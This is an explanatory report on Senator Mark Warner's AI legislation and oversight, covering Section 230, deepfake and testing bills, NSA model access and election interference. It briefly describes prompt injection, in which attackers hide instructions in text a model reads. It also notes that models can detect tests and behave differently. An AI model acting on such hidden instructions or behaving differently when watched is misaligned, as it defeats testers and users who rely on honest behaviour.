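# Senator Mark Warner on AI security, national security and legislation

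## Who Mark Warner is and the lesson he draws from social media

Mark Warner is a Democrat who has represented Virginia in the US Senate since January 2009. He became nationally known through his work on the Senate Intelligence Committee, which oversees the country's spy agencies. Over roughly the past decade, he has also been one of the more vocal senators on regulating technology companies. His work on artificial intelligence grows out of both roles and includes letters to AI companies, bills on testing and on sexual imagery, and proposals about jobs and data centers. Much of it is based on his view that Congress left social media alone for too long and must not do the same with AI.

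Warner worked in telecommunications before entering politics. In 1989 he founded Columbia Capital, a venture capital firm that bought and sold ownership of cellular markets, according to the Wireless History Foundation's *Mark Warner*. He went on to co-found FleetCall, which became the mobile carrier Nextel. His office's official biography puts his time in technology and business at 20 years. He was governor of Virginia from 2002 to 2006 and won his Senate seat in 2008. When he launched his latest campaign in December 2025, he pointed to his business success and pitched himself as the candidate best suited to tackle AI, according to an Associated Press report carried by Newsday.

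The Intelligence Committee's chairman comes from the majority party and its vice chairman from the minority, so Warner's title has changed with control of the Senate. He was vice chairman from January 2017 to February 2021, chairman until January 2025, and then vice chairman again under the Republican Tom Cotton. On November 3, 2026, he won a fourth term in what he has said was his last campaign. The unofficial count in Potomac Local News' *Mark Warner wins fourth Senate term, defeating Bert Mizusawa* (2026) gave him 60.12% to 39.62% for Mizusawa, a retired Army major general. A week later, Virginia Scope's *Warner does not commit to Schumer as Democratic leader* (2026) put the margin near 23 points. Democrats also won the Senate on election night, as Elliott (2026) reported in *Democrats Win Senate Control in a Major Blow to Trump*, and Warner expected a majority of 56 to 44. The committee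 should therefore have a Democratic chairman again in January 2027, and Warner, its top Democrat, is the obvious candidate.

His office gives him less power than his titles suggest. A company or agency that receives a senator's letter can answer it fully, answer vaguely or ignore it, and the pressure to respond comes from publicity and concern about what might follow. A committee, but not an individual senator, can subpoena witnesses and documents for a hearing, and lying to the committee is a crime. But a hearing can't force a company to change a product. That takes a law, and a bill becomes law only when both chambers pass it in the same words and the president signs it, or when two thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. Most bills also need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, which is more than the majority Warner expected.

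In the *Warner Statement on the White House's AI Legislative Framework* (2026), Sen. Mark Warner complained that the Intelligence Committee had passed bills two years in a row requiring a strategy against AI threats, and that President Trump's allies in Congress had killed those provisions both times.

### The argument from social media

Warner gave the fullest version of his comparison on the Senate floor on July 21, 2026, when he presented a package of AI legislation. The text is in Sen. Mark Warner's office's *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (2026), and the argument in it goes roughly like this:

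1. Congress stood aside while social media reshaped politics, the economy and childhood.
2. It began to ask about rules only once the problems were obvious, which was too late to prevent them.
3. AI is moving quickly, and the disruption it brings over the next five years will be enormous ("beyond jaw-dropping", in Warner's phrase).
4. So Congress should write rules for AI now, before the damage is plain.

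He drew a similar lesson from intelligence oversight, saying that the worst national security failures often come when officials recognize a threat "but fail to act until after a crisis".

Warner made parts of this argument long before the speech. In July 2018, in *Potential Policy Proposals for Regulation of Social Media and Technology Firms*, he wrote that government "has failed to adapt" to the effects of the platforms on privacy, competition and public debate. The paper was about social media and was prompted by the Intelligence Committee's investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 election. It mentioned AI only in passing, as something that would make existing problems worse. By 2026 Warner was using the government's failure to adapt to social media as a lesson for how to handle AI.

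The claim that Congress stood aside on social media needs a qualification, because Congress had legislated early. Section 230, a 1996 law, generally shields online services from liability for what their users post, and the big platforms grew up under it. When Warner tried to amend it in 2023, he remarked that when it passed "the internet we use today was not even fathomable". The law could be seen as a way of standing aside, since it removed a burden from companies and imposed none. But it is also an early rule, written before anyone could see what it would govern, and it has proved very hard to change, which makes it a strong example for those who think Congress should wait to see what AI does before regulating it.

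The second step has a problem too. By 2018 the harms were clear enough for Warner to publish a long list of remedies, and five years later he was still reintroducing bills based on some of them. Congress's late start only partly explains this. Congress could see the problem but could not agree on what to do, and starting early on AI would not by itself resolve that kind of disagreement.

Warner has given different answers over the years to the objection that early rules will be wrong or will slow a useful technology down. In 2018, eWeek reported, he said, "Some people say don't regulate because government is too slow," and suggested industry self-regulation backed by legal authority, so that the details could keep up with practice. In the 2026 speech, he argued that people adopt technologies they trust and that rules create that trust. He described his aim as "Not slowing innovation but guiding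 it." He cited electricity, the car, the airplane and the internet as technologies that flourished because "over time" the country built rules around them.

Those two words weaken the point. The history he describes supports having rules eventually, and an opponent who wants to wait could cite the same four cases. The older answer is stronger, and Warner still follows it when he drafts bills. Congress writes a general duty into law, and an agency works out the detail and revises it. In the 2018 paper, for instance, he conceded that a statutory ban on deceptive website designs might miss new tricks, and proposed giving the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency, power to update the rules. This works only if the agency has the money and the will. Warner noted in the same paper that the FTC's funding had fallen 5% since 2010, and that bodies Congress creates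 can easily be "starved of resources or authorities".

### What Warner proposed in 2018

The white paper lists options on disinformation, privacy and competition, and it is unusually frank about their defects. Warner wrote that each proposal might have flaws that would undercut its purpose, and he followed most proposals with the case against them. Techdirt's *Senator Mark Warner Lays Out Ideas For Regulating Internet Platforms* (2018) is a fair example of how skeptics responded. The writer disagreed with a lot of the paper but thought that somebody had spent real time on the consequences, good and bad.

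Warner's paper warned about deepfakes more than four years before ChatGPT was released. A deepfake is synthetic audio, image or video that convincingly shows a real person saying or doing something they didn't. Warner expected the new tools to produce "an unprecedented wave of false and defamatory content" and proposed a narrow change to Section 230. A victim would first sue the person who posted the fake and win a judgment that it was defamatory or invaded the victim's privacy. Once the victim notified the platform of the judgment, the platform would be liable if it failed to stop other users from uploading the same file. He argued that platforms could do this with the fingerprint-matching they already used to catch images of child sexual abuse.

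The court judgment is meant to address the usual worry about such schemes, that a platform afraid of lawsuits will take down anything somebody complains about, including satire. But it also makes the remedy slow, and useless against a poster nobody can identify. The remedy also does nothing about the tool that made the fake. By March 2026 Warner had widened his targets accordingly, pressing generative AI companies and makers of editing software as well as social networks (Sen. Mark Warner's office, *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media*, 2026).

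Other items on the menu matter because they come back in the AI bills:

- **Information fiduciaries.** The Yale law professor Jack Balkin had proposed that online services owe their users something like the duty a lawyer owes a client: to protect their data, and not to use it against them for the service's own benefit.
- **Portability and interoperability.** Users could take their data to a rival, and dominant platforms would have to let outside services connect to them on fair terms. The precedents came from Warner's old industry. He credited the 1996 requirement that let customers keep their phone number when they changed company with a large boost to competition.
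- **Buying power.** The government would purchase automated decision systems only if they met standards for auditing, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's technical standards agency, would write.

### Section 230 and text that a model writes

Warner's main attempt to change Section 230 is the SAFE TECH Act, which he first introduced in 2021 and reintroduced in February 2023 with four Democratic senators. The bill would keep Section 230's legal protection but add exceptions. The *SAFE TECH Act* would remove protection from any speech that a company was paid to make available, such as an advertisement, and from any speech that it "created or funded", wholly or partly. It would let people seek a court order against material likely to cause irreparable harm. It would also stop companies from using Section 230 as a defense against claims involving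 civil rights, antitrust, stalking and harassment, or wrongful death, and against suits by foreigners over human rights abuses abroad.

A less visible clause shifts the burden of proof to the company, which would have to show that it qualifies for the protection and that someone else supplied the speech.

In *Legislation to Reform Section 230 Reintroduced in the Senate, House* (2023), from his Senate office, Warner said Section 230 had "given cover to social media companies" while scams, harassment and extremism spread on their sites. Other senators want to go much further. *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (2025), from Sen. Dick Durbin's office, describes a proposal by Durbin, a Democrat, and Graham, a Republican, to repeal the whole section after two years.

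The sharpest criticism is of the civil rights exception. Reason's *The SAFE TECH Act Is Anything but Safe* quotes an objection to the 2021 version: many recent "civil rights" suits against platforms have come from white supremacists and others who claimed that a ban from the site violated their rights. Some states also protect political affiliation, so a user could sue by alleging that a platform removed a post for its politics. The bill's wording supports this reading. Under the bill, nothing in Section 230 would limit a discrimination claim, and that includes the part that protects a platform's decision to remove material. Most such suits would probably fail, but Section 230 is valuable to companies largely because it lets them end cases early and cheaply, and they would lose that benefit on these claims. This could make removing posts riskier, even though the bill is meant to get platforms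 to remove more abuse.

The 2021 bill predates the chatbots, and it is unclear whether Section 230 covers what they write. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, describes Section 230 as an immunity for publishing another person's content. That protects a social network when a user posts a lie, but when a chatbot composes a lie about someone, it is hard to say who the other person is. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* makes this argument about Wolf River, a case in which the plaintiffs allege that Google's AI-written search summaries made new assertions about them, and adds that no court had explicitly extended the immunity to generative AI. Fortune (2025) also found no rulings on the question as of that October. According to Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during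 a 2023 Supreme Court argument that such output may fall outside Section 230, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, appeared to distance his industry from the law before a Senate panel.

The opposing argument is that a model writes in response to a prompt, and the user may have worked hard to get a defamatory reply. The law professor Eric Goldman has suggested that courts could end up treating model and user as "some kind of co-creators", an idea discussed in Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026). In *Generative AI Is the Next Challenge for Section 230* (2023), the Washington technology think tank ITIF calls on Congress to extend Section 230's protection to AI output, arguing that a flood of lawsuits would stifle innovation and eventually hurt consumers.

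Under the current text of Section 230, AI companies have the weaker position. The law already treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating a piece of information as one of its authors, and a company whose model composed a sentence fits that description fairly easily. The case is less clear when the model merely repeats a passage from someone's web page. The SAFE TECH Act's language about speech a company created therefore adds less for AI than it first appears to. The Act's shift in the burden of proof would add more, since an AI company would have to prove that the words came from someone else.

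A company that loses the shield can still win the lawsuit. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, under ordinary principles of fault, in a case over false statements that ChatGPT had produced. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court found that ChatGPT's warnings meant no reasonable person could take the output as fact, and that the company's efforts to reduce errors counted against a finding of negligence. Lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner note that AI companies are also turning to the First Amendment as a defense, although it is unsettled whether a model's output counts as protected speech.

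### Two platform bills for the age of AI

The July 2026 package applies almost every part of Warner's platform agenda to AI. The clearest example is the AI AGENT Act (Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act). An AI agent is a system that acts for its user with little supervision, for instance by booking travel or managing email. Warner worries that the companies that already run the big platforms will lock out rival agents, leaving people with whichever assistant their shopping site or social network prefers. In the speech he said he planned to introduce the bill, and *A Framework for America's AI Future*, published by his office, summarizes its provisions.

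Certain large platforms would have to give agents guaranteed, secure access. In return, each agent would owe its user a duty of loyalty, which would require it to act openly and in the user's best interest. The duty would also bar the agent's maker from selling or exploiting the user's data beyond what the service strictly needs. The FTC would keep a registry of trusted agents and could quickly approve new ones and curtail those that abuse the trust. NIST would identify technical standards, including ways for an agent to prove to a website that a real user has authorized it. Users could switch agents without losing access to their accounts on covered platforms.

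Nearly all of this appeared in the 2018 paper. The duty of loyalty is Balkin's fiduciary idea, and the access right is interoperability. Warner's ACCESS Act, a bill that came between the paper and this proposal, would have let users appoint a trusted outside service to manage their privacy and account settings, and an AI agent is a far more capable version of that service.

The old objections still apply, and some are now stronger. Warner warned in 2018 that each new connection into a platform gives attackers another way in. An agent with access to someone's email, shopping accounts and credit cards is a much more valuable target than an app that could read a list of friends. He also admitted that it is difficult to say concretely what a fiduciary must do, and that a single standard might not suit every service. A loyal travel agent presumably finds the cheapest suitable flight, but it is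 less clear what loyalty requires when the user wants something harmful, or when the agent's maker also owns one of the shops. The registry is meant to keep bad agents out, but it could also favor established companies that can afford the process, which would defeat the purpose of the bill.

The SAFE AI Act (Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence) addresses the other 2018 theme, faked images of real people. It covers child sexual abuse material and intimate images made or shared without the subject's consent. In the speech, Warner said there was "absolutely no legitimate use" for a system that can generate either, and that companies must build safeguards before release.

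NIST would lead the creation of tests and benchmarks, and a model shown to be unable to produce such images would count as verified. The mechanism is milder than the rhetoric, since the summary from Sen. Mark Warner's office states that developers *may* submit their models and mentions no requirement to do so. The pressure would come from procurement, because federal agencies could not buy an untested or unverified model and would have to remove any they already had. This repeats the 2018 idea about government purchasing. It should work on companies that want federal customers, but it would have much less influence on a small developer who gives an image generator away online and has no interest in selling to the government.

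The standard is hard to meet because no finite number of tests can show that a model will never produce a forbidden image, particularly once users can modify the model. NIST would also need a way to test for material that is illegal to produce. Beyond procurement, the bill prohibits selling or making software designed to get around a model's restrictions on child abuse imagery, and it gives survivors of such abuse a right to sue in certain cases where someone uses AI to generate the material. Courts could issue orders and award fixed damages. As summarized, that right belongs only to survivors of child sexual abuse material, so an adult whose face someone puts into a fake nude would benefit from the testing and the purchasing ban but would gain no new right to sue.

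### State laws

While Congress debates, states have passed AI laws, and the Trump administration has repeatedly tried to stop them. When federal law overrides state law, it is called preemption. In 2025 congressional Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a budget bill, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with Warner in the majority. In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order threatening to withhold federal funds from states over their AI laws. In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework in which it again asked Congress for preemption.

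Warner responded to the framework the day it came out. He said it took some steps in the right direction but lacked substance and was "worse than silent" on AI-driven disinformation. He objected that it "once again raises the threat" of preempting states' ability to regulate AI where it affects their citizens and institutions, and he recalled that the administration's last attempt "to do Big AI's bidding" had lost 99 to 1. He did not mention the executive order, which had come between that vote and the framework. His name is also not among the backers of the bill to repeal the order, which Sen. Brian Schatz's office announced later that month in *Schatz, Colleagues Introduce Legislation To Repeal Trump's AI Moratorium*. His absence is weak evidence of his position, since only six senators were on the bill.

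Warner has not made clear whether he opposes all preemption or only preemption without strong federal rules to replace the state laws it removes. His March objection was unconditional and, read by itself, sounds like a defense of the states on principle. The SAFE TECH Act also supports that reading, since it expressly protects civil rights and antitrust claims under state law. But he considered the framework he was attacking nearly empty, and he could well be open to preemption that came with stronger federal rules. His 2018 paper lends some support to this second reading. In discussing a European-style privacy law for the United States, he listed among the drawbacks that leaving enforcement to the states "could result in a patchwork". He has opposed each preemption proposal on which he has taken a public position, and he has not said what federal standard, if any, would change his mind.

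## Securing AI models: from letters to mandatory testing

Warner wants a federal rule requiring the makers of the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models, to submit them for testing before the public can use them. He took about three years to reach that position, and his reasons changed during that time. He calls the whole effort AI security, a phrase that covers three different problems.

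AI security involves three problems, the first of which is protecting the model itself. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. An attacker can also tamper with it, for instance by planting corrupted examples in its training data. The second problem is misuse, where the model works as built and somebody uses it to plan a cyberattack or design a weapon. The third is the risk to other people's computers. If a model can find flaws in ordinary software faster than people can repair them, a hospital or a power company is in more danger even if it has never bought any AI.

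Securing a laboratory's servers won't stop a paying customer from misusing the model, and training a model to refuse bad requests offers little protection once a thief has the weights and can retrain it. In his July 2026 floor speech, published by his office, Warner said frontier models can help find cyber vulnerabilities, make dangerous capabilities easier to develop, "or be stolen and repurposed by hostile actors".

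### From medical errors to human control

In 2023 Warner worried mostly about products that companies were already selling or testing. That August he wrote to Google about Med-PaLM 2, a language model for medical questions that hospitals had begun testing. He feared that "premature deployment of unproven technology" would erode trust in doctors, worsen racial disparities in health and cause mistakes in diagnosis and care. A few months earlier, hundreds of researchers and executives had signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Critics replied that such warnings drew attention away from harms that were already happening, and Warner's letters that year were much closer to the critics' concerns.

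By July 2026 Warner was telling the Senate that he shared many Americans' concern that AI's effects on the country and its culture "could be catastrophic". In a September statement quoted in Gatz's *Warner Warns AI Risks 'No Longer Theoretical'* (2026), he said that American leadership meant "making sure these systems are safe, secure, and remain under human control".

This is a real but limited change of emphasis. A catastrophe for "our country and our culture" need not mean extinction, and Warner never dropped the older worries. His July package included a bill on faked sexual images as well as his testing bill. His main argument for testing is also fairly concrete. The July framework from his office describes models that can find and exploit severe software flaws on their own, faster than people can. Testers can measure that ability today by giving a model some software and seeing what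 it breaks into. Testing whether humans can keep control of a model is much harder, partly because models can sometimes detect a test and behave differently.

### Letters, promises and smaller bills

Warner began by writing to the chief executives of ten companies in April 2023, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Apple and the image generator Midjourney. He asked how they kept intruders away from their models, where their training data came from, whether outsiders tested their systems, and what they did about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. He also asked whether they followed the AI Risk Management Framework, NIST's voluntary guidance for finding and reducing the risks of an AI system. The letters did not lead to any rule. His letter about Med-PaLM 2 had a similar result. He asked whether patients knew that their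 hospital was using the model and whether it could memorize their records, and Google responded publicly that only a limited group of customers was testing it.

In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models before release and to protect unreleased weights. The testing commitment covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so Warner urged President Biden to extend the commitments to less powerful models and to those whose weights anyone can download. Biden's executive order that October required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. Warner praised the order's breadth but said that much of it only scratched the surface and that Congress still had to legislate. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, which strengthened Warner's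 case for legislation.

Warner was writing bills by then. The Federal AI Risk Management Act, which he introduced in November 2023 with Kansas Republican Jerry Moran, would have made federal agencies follow the NIST framework, but it did not pass. The Secure AI Act of 2024, with North Carolina Republican Thom Tillis, was closer to what came later. Sen. Mark Warner's office (2024) said the bill would create a voluntary database of AI security and safety incidents and an Artificial Intelligence Security Center inside the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects national security systems. The bill went to the Commerce Committee on May 1, the day it was introduced (U.S. Senate, 2024).

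That July, Warner joined Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, and three other senators in a letter to Sam Altman of OpenAI. They asked whether the company would keep its promise to devote a fifth of its computing power to safety research, whether employees could raise concerns freely, and whether the government could test its next major model before release. This letter was followed by more action than most. Altman said publicly that OpenAI was working on early access for the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body within NIST, and the company signed a voluntary agreement with it in August 2024. OpenAI had been negotiating the agreement anyway, so it is hard to say how much the senators contributed.

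The NSA center is the clearest part of these proposals to become law. Congress included it in section 6504 of the intelligence authorization act for fiscal year 2025, which passed in December 2024 as part of the annual defense bill. This was a modest win, because the NSA had already opened such a center on its own in 2023, but the law made it harder for a later director to close. Congress did not pass the incident database or the laboratory that Warner and Tillis wanted at the center, where researchers could study companies' models if the companies consented. Warner's 2026 legislation includes both again and no longer requires the companies' consent for the most advanced models.

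### July 2026: access for the NSA

Under the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, a company would have to give the NSA's center access to a frontier model at least 21 days before putting it on the market. Access means everything needed to run the model, including the weights.

The bill covers any model, or system of several models, that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. Many proposals instead use a threshold of computing power, which is easy to check but goes out of date as developers need less computing power for the same performance. Warner's definition avoids that problem, but a company can't always know what its model could be modified to do. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board within NIST would develop the tests for deciding who is covered.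 Five agencies would choose its government members, and the Secretary of Commerce would add outside experts, including some who work for AI developers. But the board would have up to 120 days to hold its first meeting, and the bill doesn't delay the duty to give access, so for the first months companies would apparently have to decide for themselves whether they were covered.

The bill makes access to models mandatory, though Warner's office calls this mandatory testing. The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) points out that the bill doesn't require government approval before release or make a company fix what the testers find. The NSA would send guidance, which the company could ignore. If the testing is unfinished on day 21, the company doesn't have to delay release.

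A company that failed to give access to its model on time would be fined at least $100,000 for each day the model was on the market without the NSA's guidance. It would first get seven days' notice, and to avoid the fine it would have to withdraw the model and hand it over. Withdrawal makes sense for a model that runs on the company's own servers, but much less for one with downloadable weights, because nobody can recall the copies. Companies would also have to enter their models in a public registry, but the daily fine would apply only to the duty to give access.

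During those three weeks, operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks, and the firms that write their software could also test the model against their own systems in a secure NSA facility. This may be the best part of the scheme, because they would learn of any weakness the model finds before the public has the same tool. Three weeks is not long to repair a power company's software, but without early access the company might first learn of the flaw from an attacker.

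Other parts of the bill deal with the large number of software flaws that AI is finding. The government runs or sponsors two public lists of known flaws, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures Program and the National Vulnerability Database, which security teams use to decide what to repair first. The bill would require changes to both so that they can handle the volume and include flaws in AI systems themselves. NIST would also start using AI to describe and sort the entries.

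A less noticed section of the bill covers software flaws that the government keeps secret. When an agency finds a hole in widely used software, officials from several departments decide whether to tell the maker or keep quiet so that spies can use it. If they keep quiet, they risk someone else finding the same hole. The bill would have the Director of National Intelligence report on whether AI has changed that risk. It probably has, since a rival with a good model can search the same code. The question is especially awkward for the NSA because it breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, and the bill would give it early access to the country's best models for finding flaws.

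Incident reporting under the July bill is voluntary. *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), from the senator's office, compares the system to aviation safety reporting, which encourages people to report problems before they become disasters. To encourage reporting, NIST would keep submissions confidential, remove the names of those affected unless they agreed to be named, and consult the developer before publishing anything about a safety incident. The weakness is that a company can choose not to report an incident that would embarrass it.

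### September 2026: a board that sets rules

Two months later, on September 24, Warner introduced a tougher bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, with Schatz and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat. He told reporters that day that "it feels like this issue has arrived" (Belmore, 2026, *Warner says AI safety can't wait*).

| | July bill | September bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | The NSA | An AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department |
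| Notice before release | 21 days | 45 days |
| What the board does | Designs tests and recommends good practice | Sets standards that developers must follow |
| Incident reports | Voluntary | Within 30 days, or 72 hours for an imminent national security threat |
| Penalty | At least $100,000 a day | Up to $250,000 per violation per day |

Suppose a company plans to release a frontier model on February 15. The September bill would require it to give the board access by January 1, and the July bill by January 25. If the company then broke one of the board's standards for 20 days, the penalty could reach $5 million (20 × $250,000). That is not much for a company with a leading model, although several violations at once would add up.

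The September board has seats for the same five agencies that would pick the July board's government members: NIST, the Commerce Department, the NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend civilian networks. The NSA goes from being the tester to one member among several. That should reassure people who dislike a spy agency collecting model weights, although the weights would still go to the government, and any place that stores them becomes a target for thieves.

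The larger change is that the standards would be binding, whereas the July board could only make recommendations. The September board would write rules for evaluating a model's ability to find and exploit software flaws and for securing the places where testing happens, and Gatz reports that developers would be legally required to comply. A board with that power may not need a formal veto. A developer that can't meet a standard in time can delay the release or pay the fines, and most would probably delay. But a very rich company in a close race could decide to treat the fines as a cost of launching, and in that case an outright power to block the release would matter.

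The bill also makes Warner's phrase "human control" more concrete. The board would set standards for how an AI agent proves its identity, which data and tools it can access, and how much it may do on its own. Developers would have to document those limits, though that wouldn't guarantee that a very capable system would respect them.

### Cruz objects

On September 29 Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that skips committee and debate and fails if a single senator objects. He had told reporters five days earlier that it "probably won't happen." Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected.

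Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) gives Cruz's reasons. He said the bill would give too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to address the "patchwork" of state AI laws, and said Congress must not legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner".

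Warner called the request "as pared down as possible" and said every member he had talked to in both parties thought the Senate needed to move. He argued that if Congress failed on safety, it might never get to other questions, such as jobs. Schatz asked whether companies heading for the biggest stock market listings in history would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price. Kim pointed to safety incidents that AI firms had disclosed in the weeks before and called the bill one part of a broader approach.

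Cruz had a point about haste. The bill was five days old and did not yet have a number, and nobody could have amended it. But Everett and Gold (2026) reported that morning, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that Cruz's own talks with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were at a standstill and that his committee would not act before the election. Cruz said he was frustrated by that too.

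Cruz's complaint about the board's power is harder to assess. Two weeks earlier, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft by Senate negotiators that would let the government stop a release and would also override state AI laws. This is probably the bill Cruz was negotiating. If so, he doesn't object to strong federal power in itself, only to who would hold it. Judges would be more independent than a board made up mostly of officials chosen by the president's appointees. But they would be slower, and few could judge technical arguments about what a model can do without relying on experts much like the board's.

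Support for mandatory testing did not strictly follow party lines. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, argued for it in a newspaper article on the day Cruz objected. Tillis, who had co-sponsored Warner's 2024 bill, talked that day about finding out what "self-imposed regs" the industry could live with, perhaps with some kind of certification. That bill was largely voluntary, so Tillis's position may not have changed, although Warner's had.

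Warner said on October 1 that he would keep pushing the AI safety bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). In an interview with Grube (2026, *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*), Schatz argued for safety rules before something "horrifying" happens. Warner draws the same argument from social media, but the disaster Schatz fears is worse.

### The voluntary alternative

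The Trump administration has preferred to cooperate with the companies. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, allows but does not require developers to offer their models for government cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release. For the February 15 launch, the developer could offer its model on January 16 at the earliest.

The voluntary arrangement was in place within weeks, while Warner's bills have not become law, and companies have their own reasons to want the government's help in finding flaws. But Warner and four other Democratic senators argued in August that the arrangement was unpredictable. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Sen. Mark Warner's office, 2026) refers to "haphazard responses" to models from Anthropic and OpenAI and to opaque standards for judging a model's risk. This criticism counters the claim that voluntary oversight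 is easier on business, because a company can't plan around officials who might decide differently each time, as it could around a fixed 45-day rule.

The company accord, a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" signed by Trump and a group of technology executives, came out on the day Cruz blocked the bill. Under it, "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". House Speaker Mike Johnson said it set out strong internal controls and layers of internal and external review. When reporters asked Trump why the public should trust the companies to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." According to Gatz's report, Warner responded that Trump had renamed the technology (the president wanted to call it "super intelligence") and told its makers to regulate themselves.

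Like the 2023 commitments that Warner had found too narrow, the accord sets no legal penalty for a company that breaks its commitments. Its signatories partly concede this problem, writing that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps". Warner and the White House therefore disagree more about whether the law should require companies to test their models now than about whether companies should test them.

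### The November outages

In November 2026, Warner responded to network outages by warning about the vulnerabilities that AI is driving, though he said there was no evidence that an AI-generated attack had caused them. His warning was about a growing danger to networks in general, which is the reasoning behind both of his testing bills. Networks also fail for ordinary reasons, such as bad updates and broken equipment, and citing these outages as an AI attack goes further than Warner did.

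## Foreign adversaries: election interference and competition with China

Warner is concerned about two separate threats involving foreign adversaries and AI. The first is that a hostile government will use AI to deceive Americans, most likely around an election. The second is that China will overtake the United States in AI, or gain control of chips, apps or networks that Americans depend on. These threats call for largely different remedies, such as labels on fake videos for the first and chip factories for the second. Warner became concerned about the first threat through an investigation that had almost nothing to do with AI.

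### Russia's campaign in 2016

Warner was vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee while it investigated Russian interference in the 2016 election. In October 2019, he and the Republican chairman, Richard Burr, released the volume of the committee's report that covered Russia's use of social media. It dealt mainly with the Internet Research Agency, a St. Petersburg organization whose staff posed online as Americans. According to the committee's *Senate Intel Committee Releases Bipartisan Report on Russia’s Use of Social Media* (2019), the agency tried to harm Hillary Clinton's chances and support Donald Trump "at the direction of the Kremlin". The finding was more credible because it came from a committee with a Republican majority while Trump was president.

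Most of the material played on race, immigration and guns rather than dealing directly with the candidates. The operatives targeted African Americans more than any other group, and Facebook users engaged 11.2 million times with one Russian page, "Blacktivist".

Early press coverage focused on advertisements, a small part of the campaign. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* reports that Russia's Internet Research Agency spent about $100,000 on ads over two years, equal to 8% of its costs for one month. The agency published far more for free, including over 61,500 Facebook posts, 116,000 Instagram posts and 10.4 million tweets. Its Instagram activity rose by 238% after Election Day.

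These numbers measure effort and attention, and the committee's findings don't estimate how many votes changed. Tom Cotton, the Arkansas Republican, made the skeptical case in 2024, citing the committee's own work to say that Twitter users alone had produced more election content in about three hours of 2016 than all the Russian agents combined. The comparison is useful, but it ignores targeting. A small amount of material aimed at one group can matter more than its share of the total suggests.

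Warner concluded that "we cannot expect social media companies to take adequate precautions on their own". The committee recommended that companies and the government share more information, and that Congress consider requiring disclosure of who paid for online political ads. Warner had proposed such a rule in 2017 in the Honest Ads Act, which Congress has not passed.

AI mainly makes election interference cheaper. In 2016 Russia had to pay a large staff to write posts that could pass as American, and a language model can now produce the same volume for very little money.

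### The Munich accord and Warner's letters

In February 2024, companies including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok signed a pact on election deepfakes at the Munich Security Conference. They voluntarily agreed to adopt "reasonable precautions" (O'Brien and Swenson, 2024, *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*). Warner, who had warned about deepfakes since 2018, backed the pact in a joint statement with the South Carolina Republican Lindsey Graham. The senators wrote that the threat required "urgent action" (Warner and Graham, 2024, *Statement of U.S. Sens. Mark R. Warner and Lindsey Graham*).

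The text is in the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024). The companies promised to develop ways of marking AI-made content, to look for deceptive fakes on their platforms and "appropriately address" them, and to tell the public what they were doing. The promises had three large gaps:

- They covered audio, video and images, so a false news article that a model had written fell outside them.
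- They did not apply to models intended mainly for business customers.
- They ran only through 2024.

In May, Warner wrote to the accord's signatories and gave them ten days to answer nine questions, which his office reproduced in *Senate Intel Chairman Pushes Companies to Follow Through On Commitments* (2024). The questions left much less room for vague answers than the accord had. He asked whether the companies attached a record of origin to the media their products made, and whether their licenses required the same of other firms that built on those products. He also asked how victims of impersonation could report it, and whether social media companies would join a shared database of forbidden content.

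Twenty companies replied, while Gen, Inflection, NetApp and Nota did not, according to *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies* (2024), published by Senator Mark Warner's office. Warner credited the companies that replied for clear policies and for testing their products before release, but he found "a very concerning lack of specificity and resourcing on enforcement". Few companies gave users a clear way to report impersonation, and he saw little sustained work with local news outlets and election officials. He was most concerned that the companies had no robust, standard way to warn one another about fakes.

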